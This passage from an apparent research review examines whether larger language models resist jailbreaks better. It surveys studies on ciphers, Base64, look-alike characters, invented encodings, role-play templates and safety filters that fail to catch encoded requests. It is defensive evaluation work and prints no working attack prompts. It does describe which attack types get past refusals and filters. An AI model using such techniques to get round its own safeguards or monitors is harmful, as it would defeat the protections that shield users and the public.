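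Common encodings now seem to add little risk on average. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) reports an average ASR of 11.0 percent for rule-based encodings, tested on four models, compared with 10.0 percent for plain requests. The MLCommons benchmark had a similar result. These averages don't show whether models read the encoded text and refused or could not read it, so they are only moderate evidence that refusal training now covers common encodings.

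Ordinary safety training can improve refusals in both plain and encoded text without closing the gap between them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested this on Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version from each stage of its later training. They measured the harm gap, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. From the first stage to the last, the harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in text with look-alike characters. The encoded score was 35 points below the plain-text score at the start and 34 points below it at the end.

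This result supports a weaker version of mismatched generalization. Training did affect how the model responded to altered text, but the model remained much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in that text than in ordinary text. The result comes from one training recipe and one small model size, and it does not show what would happen if a developer trained specifically on that encoding.

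Unfamiliar encodings remain a larger problem. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) found that attacks using newly invented encodings succeeded more as models became more capable. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) reports that newer frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can learn an unfamiliar cipher without extra training, and that their refusals are much weaker in it. Maskey and colleagues had found that models from 2024 were limited to ciphers common in their training data. Because the newer models don't have this limit, a developer cannot cover every encoding they can read by listing the known ones.

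Yet the strongest model is not always the most exposed to unfamiliar forms. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* also tested less familiar reformulations, which had an average ASR of 46.3 percent across eight models. The rates were 21 to 45 percent for the old and fairly weak Vicuna 13B, 50 to 60 percent for GPT-4o-mini, and 13 to 32 percent for GPT-5. The study suggests that Vicuna's weaker reasoning kept its rate down. GPT-5 could presumably reason through the reformulations, so its lower rate probably comes from better refusal.

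These three models fit the rise and fall that the threshold explanation allows, although they differ in many other ways. GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o-mini in absolute terms, but its refusals still depended heavily on the form of the request. It gave harmful answers to only 2.5 percent of the plain requests, and the reformulations raised that rate at least fivefold.

Reasoning might help a model refuse unsafe requests written in forms its training did not cover, but it does not always make models safer, even on plain requests. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode off and on. With reasoning off, the share of unsafe answers fell from 47.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 18.3 percent at 8 billion. Turning reasoning on raised the share at every size, by between 1.7 and 9.1 points,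 though the smallest increase could be due to chance. So better reasoning may help a small model decode a request without making it more likely to refuse.

Developers can also put a separate filter around the model. Wei and colleagues argue for "safety-capability parity", the principle that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter cannot recognize a dangerous request in an encoding it is unable to read, and filters are usually smaller than the models behind them. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Neither blocked more than 2% of harmful requests written in ciphers.

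They could not determine whether the filters had failed to decode the ciphers or had decoded them and still let the requests through. More safety training can fix only the second problem. They also point to DecipherGuard, a 2025 system that decodes a request before checking it, which fixes much of the failure on encoded text. This should work well for known encodings, but a new one can still get through if the decoder doesn't recognize it.

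Checking the model's output can help when the answer is in plain text. Maskey and colleagues tested Llama Guard as a filter on GPT-4o's input and output. When it checked only the encoded input, GPT-4o still decoded 41 percent of harmful instructions exactly, almost the same as without a filter. Checking the output reduced this to 5 percent, with almost no loss on harmless text.

A filter as capable as the main model could read nearly everything the model can, but it would be expensive to run. *Unread or Unenforced?* cites a 2026 result by Fairoze and colleagues that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can catch every dangerous prompt. Greater capability therefore makes better safeguards possible, but developers have to use more computation to run them.

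## The case that training matters more than size

The third view is that a model's parameter count alone predicts little about how well it refuses. The text it learned from, the refusals it practiced on and the training method matter more. For example, Nguyen and colleagues made one model far safer by changing only its safety training.

Size could still matter indirectly if larger models learn more from the same safety training. To separate the two effects, researchers have to compare models of different sizes with and without that training.

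### Size with and without safety training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison on a large scale. Zaremba and colleagues cited it for their view that size alone had brought little robustness. The final version appeared in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

Howe and colleagues used two open-weight model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Pythia suits the question because its developers trained every size on the same data in the same way. Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers, which choose between two labels instead of writing text, and fine-tuned them on six tasks. These included spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and picking the more harmless of two chatbot conversations.

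The attacks added a short string of meaningless text to the input. One attack chose the string at random, and two others searched for a string that would cause a mistake. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of inputs that a model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

In models without safety training, size helped on some tasks and not on others. On film reviews, the main search attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models did somewhat better on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

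Chance explains some of this unevenness. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an early account of the same project, compared copies of Pythia models with up to about 1 billion parameters, saved at slightly different points near the end of pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, the copies differed widely in robustness. Random factors like this could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes even more than increasing it tenfold.

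The pattern became clearer with adversarial training, in which researchers attack a model, add the attacked inputs to its training data with the correct labels, train it again and repeat. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round takes more computation on a larger model, and larger models needed more computation in total. Needing fewer examples matters most when examples are scarce, for instance when people have to write them by hand.

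Larger models also did better when the string appeared near the end of the input instead of at the very end, where it had been during training. When it appeared at the start, the training did not reliably protect models of any size. Training on random strings, the closest thing in the experiment to noise, protected small models from the search attack more than it protected large models. The early account reported the opposite, so this result may not be stable.

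Howe and colleagues then asked whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra computation. Let D be the computation a developer spends on adversarial training, and A the computation an attacker needs to keep a success rate of 2 percent. Their results for the spam task roughly follow a straight line on logarithmic axes, which means that

A = c · D^s.

At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, s was below 1, so if the developer doubles D, the attacker needs less than twice as much computation to keep up. If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only about 1.4 times as much. By this measure attackers had the advantage, but larger models took more computation to attack at the same D. Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

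### From classification to refusal

Classification has advantages for studying size. Every input has one correct label, so the researchers did not need a judge. Even the smallest models could do most of the tasks, so the researchers could compare models across a more than thousandfold range of sizes. A test of refusal would not have allowed this, because when Howe and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, only the models with 3 billion or more parameters refused over 90 percent of them.

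But a classifier always returns a label, while a chatbot can misunderstand a request, answer it badly or answer only part of it. A chatbot's refusal training also competes with its training to follow instructions, whereas a classifier is never rewarded for being helpful. The attacks in the experiment left the original text intact, while typos and ciphers change the words. The experiment is good evidence that size does not automatically bring robustness, but it can't show how often a large model will refuse a misspelled request.

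In the study's one test of refusal, larger models resisted attacks better. Howe and colleagues attacked the Qwen2.5 chat models, which had already had safety training, and counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack. Robustness rose with every step in size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They think this is because larger models learn more from the same safety training. That explanation fits their results on adversarial training, but Alibaba, which developed Qwen, may also have trained the sizes differently.

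The classification results apply most directly to safety filters, which are often classifiers themselves. Larger filters are not always more accurate either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma filter classified 62.4 percent of prompts correctly, while the 9-billion version classified 54.7 percent correctly. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9 percent with 1 billion parameters and 48.4 percent with 8 billion. The most accurate filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, lost more than half its accuracy on prompts that did not come from public benchmarks. It may have learned those benchmarks instead of learning to recognize unsafe prompts in general.

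### Altered requests across model families

Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, tested altered unsafe requests on seven open-weight models. The four kinds of alteration were invisible characters, look-alike letters, structural changes (such as reordered characters and split words), and encodings. The structural changes are the closest to noise. The table lists the models by size.

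| Model | ASR, structural changes (%) | ASR, encodings (%) | Average ASR, all four kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 44 | 94 | 58.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 84 | 90 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 70 | 78 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 66 | 40 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 86 | 60 | 78.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32 | 28 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 72 | 64.0 |

The averages do not follow model size. GPT-OSS 20B was by far the safest model, although DeepSeek-R1 32B is larger. It was also among the three safest in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, so its result here is probably not due to chance. Among the DeepSeek models, the 8B version had about half the ASR of both the 7B and the 14B. Sarabamoun concludes that architecture and training matter more than parameter count.

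DeepSeek made its four models by further training existing models on the output of its large reasoning model, and the 8B version started from a different base model than the 7B and 14B versions did. This supports the idea that a model's origins matter, but it also makes the models harder to compare by size, because they are not one family trained in one way. The 8B model's advantage also nearly disappears under structural changes, where its ASR was 66 percent, compared with 70 percent for the 7B model.

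The study also used only ten unsafe requests, altered in many ways, so the published confidence intervals of about 7 points are probably too narrow. It gives no results for the unaltered requests, so it can't show how much the alterations changed each model's behavior. Mistral 7B may have scored badly mainly because it rarely refuses unsafe requests even when they are unaltered.

The scoring relied mostly on keywords, with manual checks of unclear cases. A keyword judge can mistake a confused answer for a harmful one, because neither contains the usual phrases of a refusal. This may explain why 94 percent of Phi-3 Mini's answers to encoded requests were scored as harmful. Many small models can barely decode such requests, so it would be surprising if one with 3.8 billion parameters answered nearly all of them harmfully.

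### Seven models and two judges

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, also tested seven open-weight models, these with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received 250 prompts, 50 each of five kinds: direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, commands to ignore safety rules, and obfuscation. The obfuscated prompts used a mix of ciphers, common encodings, number-for-letter swaps, split words and other languages.

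They compared size with ASR using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which depends only on the order of the models. It is −1 if every larger model has a lower ASR than every smaller one, +1 if the order is the other way round, and near 0 if there is no consistent order. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank by size and its rank by ASR. The result was ρ = −0.64 with p = 0.12, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 12 percent of the time. Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not significantly predict robustness.

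A non-significant result is a weak finding with only seven models. At that sample size, ρ must reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the true correlation were −0.64, as estimated, a study of this size would miss it more than half the time. The same ρ from 11 models would have been significant. The estimate is fairly strong and suggests that larger models are safer, so the study leaves the question open.

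The results for obfuscated prompts alone better support the view that size matters little. ASR was between 56 and 72 percent for all seven models, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (60 percent) did about as well as Phi-4 with 14 billion (62 percent). The ρ calculated from these rates is only about −0.19. Most of the apparent advantage of larger models therefore came from the other kinds of prompt.

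These rates depend on a lenient judge. Niloy and Rahaman used Phi-4, one of the seven models under test, to sort the answers, and counted partly harmful answers as successes. Phi-4 rated only 7.1 percent of the answers to obfuscated prompts as fully harmful. Nobody has properly checked its labels against human ones, and in a preliminary check a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 did.

The study also shows how a poor judge can create an apparent difference between models. Niloy and Rahaman first used a judge based on fixed rules, which counted an answer as a refusal if it was very short or contained a phrase from a list. By this standard, Llama 3 8B had an ASR of 16.8 percent and Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 40.8 percent. Because the models are the same size and one generation apart, this gap would have been strong evidence that training matters. With Phi-4 as the judge, the rates were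 17.2 and 18.4 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

The main cause was that the list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, while Llama 3.1 often wrote curly ones, so the judge missed refusals such as "I can't help with that." At least 49 of the 102 Llama 3.1 answers judged harmful were refusals of this kind. Counting them as refusals lowers the model's ASR from 40.8 to 21.2 percent, which removes most of the gap. The judge's rules also counted many failed attempts to decode a prompt as successful attacks.

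### Models of the same size

Comparing models of equal size shows the effect of training more directly. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* includes two generations of the same model line. The models sorted 500 requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories, such as setting an alarm or playing music, first with clean spelling and then with random typos. The typos lowered Qwen2-7B's accuracy by 11.7 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by only 1.3. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, so the difference must come from something else that changed between the generations, most likely the training.

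But the newer model did not end up much better at reading misspelled requests. Qwen2-7B fell from 71.8 percent on clean text to about 60 with typos, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 62.4 to about 61. The newer model was more consistent largely because it did worse on clean text. The comparison also used only one random set of typos, on a task unrelated to refusal. It shows that sensitivity to typos can change a lot while size stays the same, but not that newer models refuse misspelled requests more reliably.

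Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, made a similar comparison for refusal. They estimated harmful reachability, the total probability of the harmful answers a model could give to a request. For a request x and answers y up to a fixed length, this is

H(x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over all harmful y.

Nobody can check every possible answer, so one study followed only the most likely openings and added up the probabilities of those that a judge considered harmful. This can reveal differences that an ordinary test misses. All four models in the study refused all 100 plain requests when they always chose the most probable next token.

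Harmful reachability was 0.211 for Mistral 7B, 0.004 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral 7B was therefore about 50 times as likely as Qwen2.5 7B to begin a harmful answer, although the two models are the same size. Qwen2.5 1.5B also had a reachability of 0.004, with less than a quarter of the parameters of the 7B version.

The two Qwen models also scored almost the same under attack. Kapoor and colleagues put each request into 18 fixed jailbreak templates, mostly role-play and similar framings, and took the highest reachability. It was 0.906 for the 1.5B model and 0.907 for the 7B model, compared with 0.782 for Mistral 7B and 0.144 for Llama 3.1 8B. Using only the highest of the 18 results may hide differences between models that both do very badly, and Qwen2.5 7B was itself the judge. Still, the two sizes of Qwen scored much closer together than models of similar size from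 different developers.

Training also involves chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often 150 models, each with 1 billion parameters, failed to refuse about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. They pretrained three models separately on each of 25 datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order.

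Differences between datasets accounted for 49 percent of the variation in that rate, differences between runs on the same dataset for 32 percent, and the order of the safety examples for 19 percent. The 49 percent figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 70 percent. About half the variation came from chance events in training, even though size and safety data were the same throughout.

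This matters for every comparison of sizes, because researchers nearly always test only one model at each size. Chang and colleagues found that using a single model's failure rate to estimate the average for its dataset gives a standard error of 3.44 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so a gap of up to 9 or 10 points could be due to chance. Vega and colleagues' typo test compared two sizes of Llama 2 and two sizes of Vicuna. If larger models vary as much, the gaps between sizes in that test are too small to show an effect of size.

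### Why larger models may still look safer

The main reply to this view is that good training and large size tend to go together in practice. Developers usually put more effort into their largest models, and larger models may learn more from each example of a refusal. Someone choosing among available models may therefore find that the larger ones refuse more reliably, whether the cause is size, training or both.

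*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) found that ASR fell steeply as model size increased. Pal sent 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak prompts. In the Qwen2.5 family, the ASR for the jailbreak prompts was 70.8 percent at 0.5 billion parameters, 51.2 percent at 7 billion and 12.6 percent at 72 billion. For Llama models, it was 65.6 percent at 1 billion parameters, 53.8 percent at 3 billion and 17.4 percent at 70 billion.

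Pal contrasts this with HarmBench, where Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Pal's smallest models are much smaller than that. This could explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because the largest drop in the Qwen2.5 family was between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Kapoor and colleagues' result is easier to reconcile with Pal's, since they compared only two fairly small Qwen models.

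Several other things changed along with size in Pal's experiment. Pal ran the small models in compressed form on a free cloud-computing service, while commercial providers ran the large ones. The settings that control randomness in the answers also differed, and the large Llama model came from an earlier release than the small ones. Compression and randomness settings may account for part of the trend. Users can choose these separately, whereas a model's size and training come together, so users have little reason to separate the effects of those two.

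Larger models were safer in Pal's test, but not clearly less sensitive. The jailbreak prompts raised the ASR by 59.0 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and by 10.8 in the largest. Pal argues that changes in log-odds are a fairer comparison, because the models started from very different rates:

shift = logit(ASR with jailbreak prompts) − logit(ASR with plain requests).

The shift ranged from 1.7 to 2.9 across the twelve models, so the jailbreak prompts multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 6 to 18. The shift averaged 2.3 for the six small models and 2.0 for the six large ones. Pal estimates that this small difference would nearly vanish if the judge wrongly flagged just 1 percent of harmless answers. Measured this way, the larger models' advantage was already present in their answers to plain requests.

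The trend also had exceptions. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had an ASR of 25.4 percent, less than half that of Llama 3.2 3B. Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion, had an ASR of 41.0 percent, though it uses only about 13 billion parameters for each token. *JailBound* (2026) reports that a mid-sized model was the most vulnerable in each of three series: Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 12B. Panfilov and colleagues had found that early Llama models resisted attack far better than their capability predicted.

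Size is a reasonable first guide to how refusal will differ between two models from the same family when one is at least ten times larger and nothing else is known about them. It is a poor guide between families or between neighboring sizes, where differences in training and luck can easily have a larger effect than the extra parameters.

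## How the strength of the alteration changes the answer

Much of the disagreement about size comes from comparing different kinds of alteration. Results that favor larger models mostly involve typos or rewording, which nearly every model can read, while results that count against them mostly involve encodings, which only capable models can read. Researchers also differ on whether an unusable answer counts as safe, and weak models give many unusable answers.

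Both points fit into one formula. When someone sends an unsafe request in altered form, the chance of a usable harmful answer is

P = r × (1 − d) × u,

where r is the chance that the model reads the request correctly, d is the chance that it refuses a request it has read, and u is the chance that its answer is good enough to use. This adds answer quality to the two-part formula for encodings.

The formula is a way to explain results, not a tested law. It is true by definition as long as a model never gives a usable harmful answer to a request it has misread. But nobody seems to have measured all three factors in the same models, so the evidence for each comes from different experiments.

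### An example with invented numbers

| Alteration and model | r | d | u | Usable harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise, small model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| Light noise, large model | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Heavy encoding, small model | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Heavy encoding, large model | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 10.8 |

Under light noise, the large model is safer because it answers only 2 percent of the unsafe requests it can read, compared with 10 percent for the small model. This difference outweighs the large model's slightly better reading of the requests and its much better answers.

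Under heavy encoding, the large model still refuses a larger share of the requests it decodes, but it decodes 40 times as many as the small model and gives 36 times as many usable harmful answers. To match the small model's 0.3 percent rate of usable harmful answers, it would have to refuse about 99.6 percent of the requests it decodes.

In this example, the large model's refusal rate falls from 0.98 to 0.85 because its refusal training covers encoded text less well, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. If the rate had stayed at 0.98, the large model would have given usable harmful answers to 1.4 percent of the encoded requests, which is higher than the small model's rate but lower than the large model's own rate under light noise. A large model can therefore be less safe than a small one on encoded requests even if encoding does not weaken its refusals.

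### Reading the request

Zhuo and colleagues measured how well models read text as it is altered more heavily, using grade-school math problems instead of unsafe requests. They inserted one, two or three meaningless characters after every character in the problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | Clean text | One inserted | Two inserted | Three inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
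| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning on | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning on | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning off | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

All the scores are within 3 points of each other on clean text, but they range from 10 to 88.5 percent with a single inserted character. With reasoning on, the larger Qwen3 model leads the smaller one by less than 1 point on clean text, 22 points with one inserted character, 45 with two and 34 with three. Capability therefore makes the most difference at intermediate strengths, where only some models can still read the text.

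These scores depend on both reading and problem-solving, but most of the loss seems to come from reading. With one inserted character and reasoning off, Qwen3 30B correctly restated 22 percent of the problems before solving them. It solved 93 percent of those, almost the same as on clean text, but only about 30 percent of the rest, which it restated wrongly or not at all. Some of this difference could arise because easy problems are also easier to restate.

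Longer text is harder to read at the same density of noise. When Zhuo and colleagues put a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem, this model's accuracy with one inserted character fell from 43 to 5 percent. The same introduction lowered its accuracy on clean text by only about 1 point. A model might therefore read a short altered request but fail to read a long one.

Larger models read altered text better, but the benefit soon levels off when the alteration is milder. When Qwen3 models received the problems one character at a time, with nothing inserted, the 1.7-billion-parameter model kept 69 percent of its normal accuracy, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept 95 percent, almost as much as the 32-billion-parameter model. Size also does not fully determine performance. With one inserted character, Llama 3.1 70B did much worse than Qwen3 30B, which has less than half as many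 parameters.

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) measured how often five small open-weight models misread unsafe requests. The models received 300 requests in plain form and in six altered forms, and a judge model sorted the answers into harmful, safe, misread and unclear.

Llama 3.2 3B misread 92 percent of the requests in Base64, and Llama 3.1 8B misread 27 percent. Gemma 3 4B misread 96 percent, compared with 16 percent for Gemma 2 9B. These figures may overstate how much better the larger models read Base64, because Maddula counted a short refusal as a safe response whether or not the model had understood the request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that Llama 3.1 8B cannot decode Base64 at all, so that model probably refused many requests without understanding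 them.

### Refusing a request once it is read

Such refusals make d the hardest factor to measure. Zhang and colleagues found a clear example when they tested models on text in a stylized alphabet. Mistral 7B could not decode any of it and refused every request, harmful or harmless. Qwen2.5 7B decoded all of it and refused 86 percent of the harmful requests but only 9 percent of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would make Mistral look like the safer model, even though it refused requests whether or not they were harmful.

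Plain requests avoid this problem because almost every chat model can read them, so the share of harmful answers mostly reflects d. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with reasoning off and found that refusal improved with size only up to about 4 billion parameters, where 16.4 percent of answers were unsafe. The models' reading leveled off at about the same size in the character-by-character test. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ran in compressed form and the two smaller ones did not, which may have affected the comparison.

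Testing whether this advantage survives heavier alterations requires a wide range of models and attacks. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, and two larger models for comparison. They gave each model 70 harmful questions, both plain and with eleven kinds of attack, and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers.

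Among the 59 small models, size had almost no relation to average ASR (rank correlation ρ = +0.11). But larger models tended to be more vulnerable to two attacks that wrap the request in a long, readable prompt (ρ = +0.44 and +0.50, both statistically significant after correction for the number of tests). The amount of training text predicted ASR on plain requests better than size did, and models trained on more text tended to have a lower ASR (ρ = −0.49).

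The reversal is clear in StableLM 2. The 1.6-billion-parameter chat version answered 76 percent of the plain requests harmfully, compared with 19 percent for the 12-billion version. On the two elaborate attacks, the larger version did worse, with ASRs of 86 and 94 percent, compared with 66 and 80 percent for the smaller one.

The other large model was less consistent. Qwen3 14B had an ASR of 96 percent on one of the two attacks, well above the ASRs of the three smaller Qwen3 models. On the other attack, its ASR was 10 percent, compared with 49 to 70 percent for the smaller models. Two larger models are too few to establish how often the advantage of size disappears.

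Attack success rate (ASR) also can't show that larger models are less willing to refuse elaborate requests, because it depends on whether a model understands the request as well as whether it refuses. Wang and colleagues think the small models often fail to follow a complicated prompt. The smaller of two MobiLlama models, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered 53 percent of plain requests harmfully, but only 2 percent when people had written the same requests into role-play and similar prompts. The lower figure therefore overstates how safe the model is.

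To check this explanation, Wang and colleagues had another model score how relevant the answers were to the original requests. The families that resisted complex attacks best gave the least relevant answers, and their answers lost the most relevance between plain and complex requests. The positive correlations with size may therefore arise mostly because larger models have a higher r, rather than a lower d. Small models were also hard to attack in low-resource languages, mainly because they barely knew those languages.

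These attacks mostly changed the wording or context of a request, or added text to it, so the correlations of +0.44 and +0.50 do not show how strongly size would affect refusal under typos or ciphers. They do support the general pattern in the example, where a large model's better refusals protect it against simple requests but may not make up for its better understanding of complicated ones.

### Giving a usable answer

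Before 2024, researchers often counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that this could be misleading. An earlier study had reported a 43 percent attack success rate against GPT-4 after translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, most of the answers were empty or incoherent.

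They introduced StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests with a judge that scores both willingness and quality:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, and Souly and colleagues rescale both ratings to a 0 to 1 scale. A refusal therefore scores zero, and so does a willing answer that is neither specific nor convincing. In the three-factor formula, this score mixes u with r, because a model that misreads a request also gives an answer of little use.

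Souly and colleagues compared the judges against five people's ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases overestimated harm by 0.48 on average. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's judge each overestimated it by about 0.01.

Souly and colleagues then tested whether the attacks themselves made answers worse. They applied 37 attack methods to requests and gave them to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin rarely refused anything, so any loss of quality had to come from how well it read or answered the requests. They also applied the methods to ordinary exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that were best at getting past other models' refusals tended to lower the quality of answers most. Unusual encodings often seemed especially damaging.

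Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss of quality its name. Judging an answer to a dangerous question takes expertise, so they used math and biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them, usually through standing instructions or fine-tuning. They then attacked the models and measured

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) / normal accuracy,

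counting only questions that the attacked model did not refuse. A model that normally gets 80 percent right and gets 60 percent right under attack pays a tax of 25 percent. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92 percent, depending on the attack.

Nikolić and colleagues found that most attacks reduced answer quality about as much in larger models as in smaller ones, across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. If this were generally true, a heavily altered request would get a degraded answer however capable the model was.

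Newer models show the opposite trend. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, measured how much performance five Claude models lost under 28 attacks, 19 of which used ciphers. They tested the models on five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. For each attack, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best result, since a real attacker would do the same.

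The average tax was 33.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with the most reasoning. It fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the next model for attacks without ciphers and then stayed low, but it fell more gradually for complex ciphers. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models and found a strong correlation (0.79) between decoding a cipher and answering correctly. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, so part of the fall in the tax comes from better decoding.

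Multiple-choice questions may make the trend look weaker than it is. A model that can't read a question can still guess, which limits how much accuracy it can lose. A weaker model can lose less because its normal accuracy is closer to chance.

The two studies of the tax may disagree partly because their attacks alter the question differently. In the study by Nikolić and colleagues, the attacks with the highest tax used another model to rewrite the prompt, which can distort the question or bury it in distracting text. Even a more capable model may not recover what the rewriting lost. Zhu and colleagues' ciphers and templates keep all the information in the question, so a more capable model can recover more of it. The models in the two studies are also more than a generation apart.

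Attacks still reduce the performance of even the strongest models on difficult work. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8 percent on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 percent on those that mostly needed recall. The loss also grew with the amount of text that the attack added. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40 percent of its performance on average. An encoding might therefore have little effect on an answer that needs only a few facts but spoil one that needs a long chain of reasoning.

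Zhu and colleagues measured the loss of answer quality separately from refusal, and Anthropic's current filters stopped most of their attacks. They also studied only one model family and assumed that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Still, their results are better evidence about recent models than the older Llama results are. They suggest that poor answers will give less and less protection against encoded requests.

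### Whether an unusable answer counts as safe

The judge decides which of the three factors enter the ASR. The table applies three possible judges to the invented models from the example.

| What the judge counts as a success | Light noise: small, large (%) | Heavy encoding: small, large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A usable harmful answer | 4.5, 1.9 | 0.3, 10.8 |
| Any attempt at the harmful task | 9.0, 2.0 | 1.0, 12.0 |
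| Any answer that is not a refusal | 19.0, 3.0 | 99.0, 32.0 |

The last row is based on the assumption that a model always answers a request it misreads, even if the answer is unrelated. Under heavy encoding, the small model looks about three times as dangerous as the large one by this judge, but far safer by the other two. If the small model refused everything it couldn't read, its score would fall from 99 percent to 1 percent, so a refusal count can give a weak model almost any score, depending on how it responds to requests it can't read.

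Real judges make errors of this kind in both directions. Llama 3.1's curly apostrophes led one judge to count real refusals as harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge counted an answer as a refusal when the model had only repeated the encoded text. They list twelve faults in their measurements, six of which made models look safer than they were.

Sorting out the misread requests gives a clearer picture. The table shows Maddula's results for two models as the alterations become harder to read.

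| Form of request | Mistral 7B: harmful, misread (%) | Gemma 2 9B: harmful, misread (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.0, 0.3 | 12.0, 0.0 |
| Look-alike letters | 58.7, 18.3 | 10.3, 0.0 |
| Numbers for letters | 8.3, 84.3 | 2.3, 3.0 |
| Base64 | 0.0, 96.7 | 0.7, 16.3 |

Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to Base64 requests at about the same rate, but Mistral misread nearly every request, while Gemma gave safe responses to 83 percent of them. Mistral often wrote that it had decoded the text and then did something unrelated. For example, it answered a request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*.

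Mistral did not become much more cautious when it could read an altered request. It understood at most 47 of the 300 requests in which numbers replaced letters, and it gave harmful answers to 25 of those.

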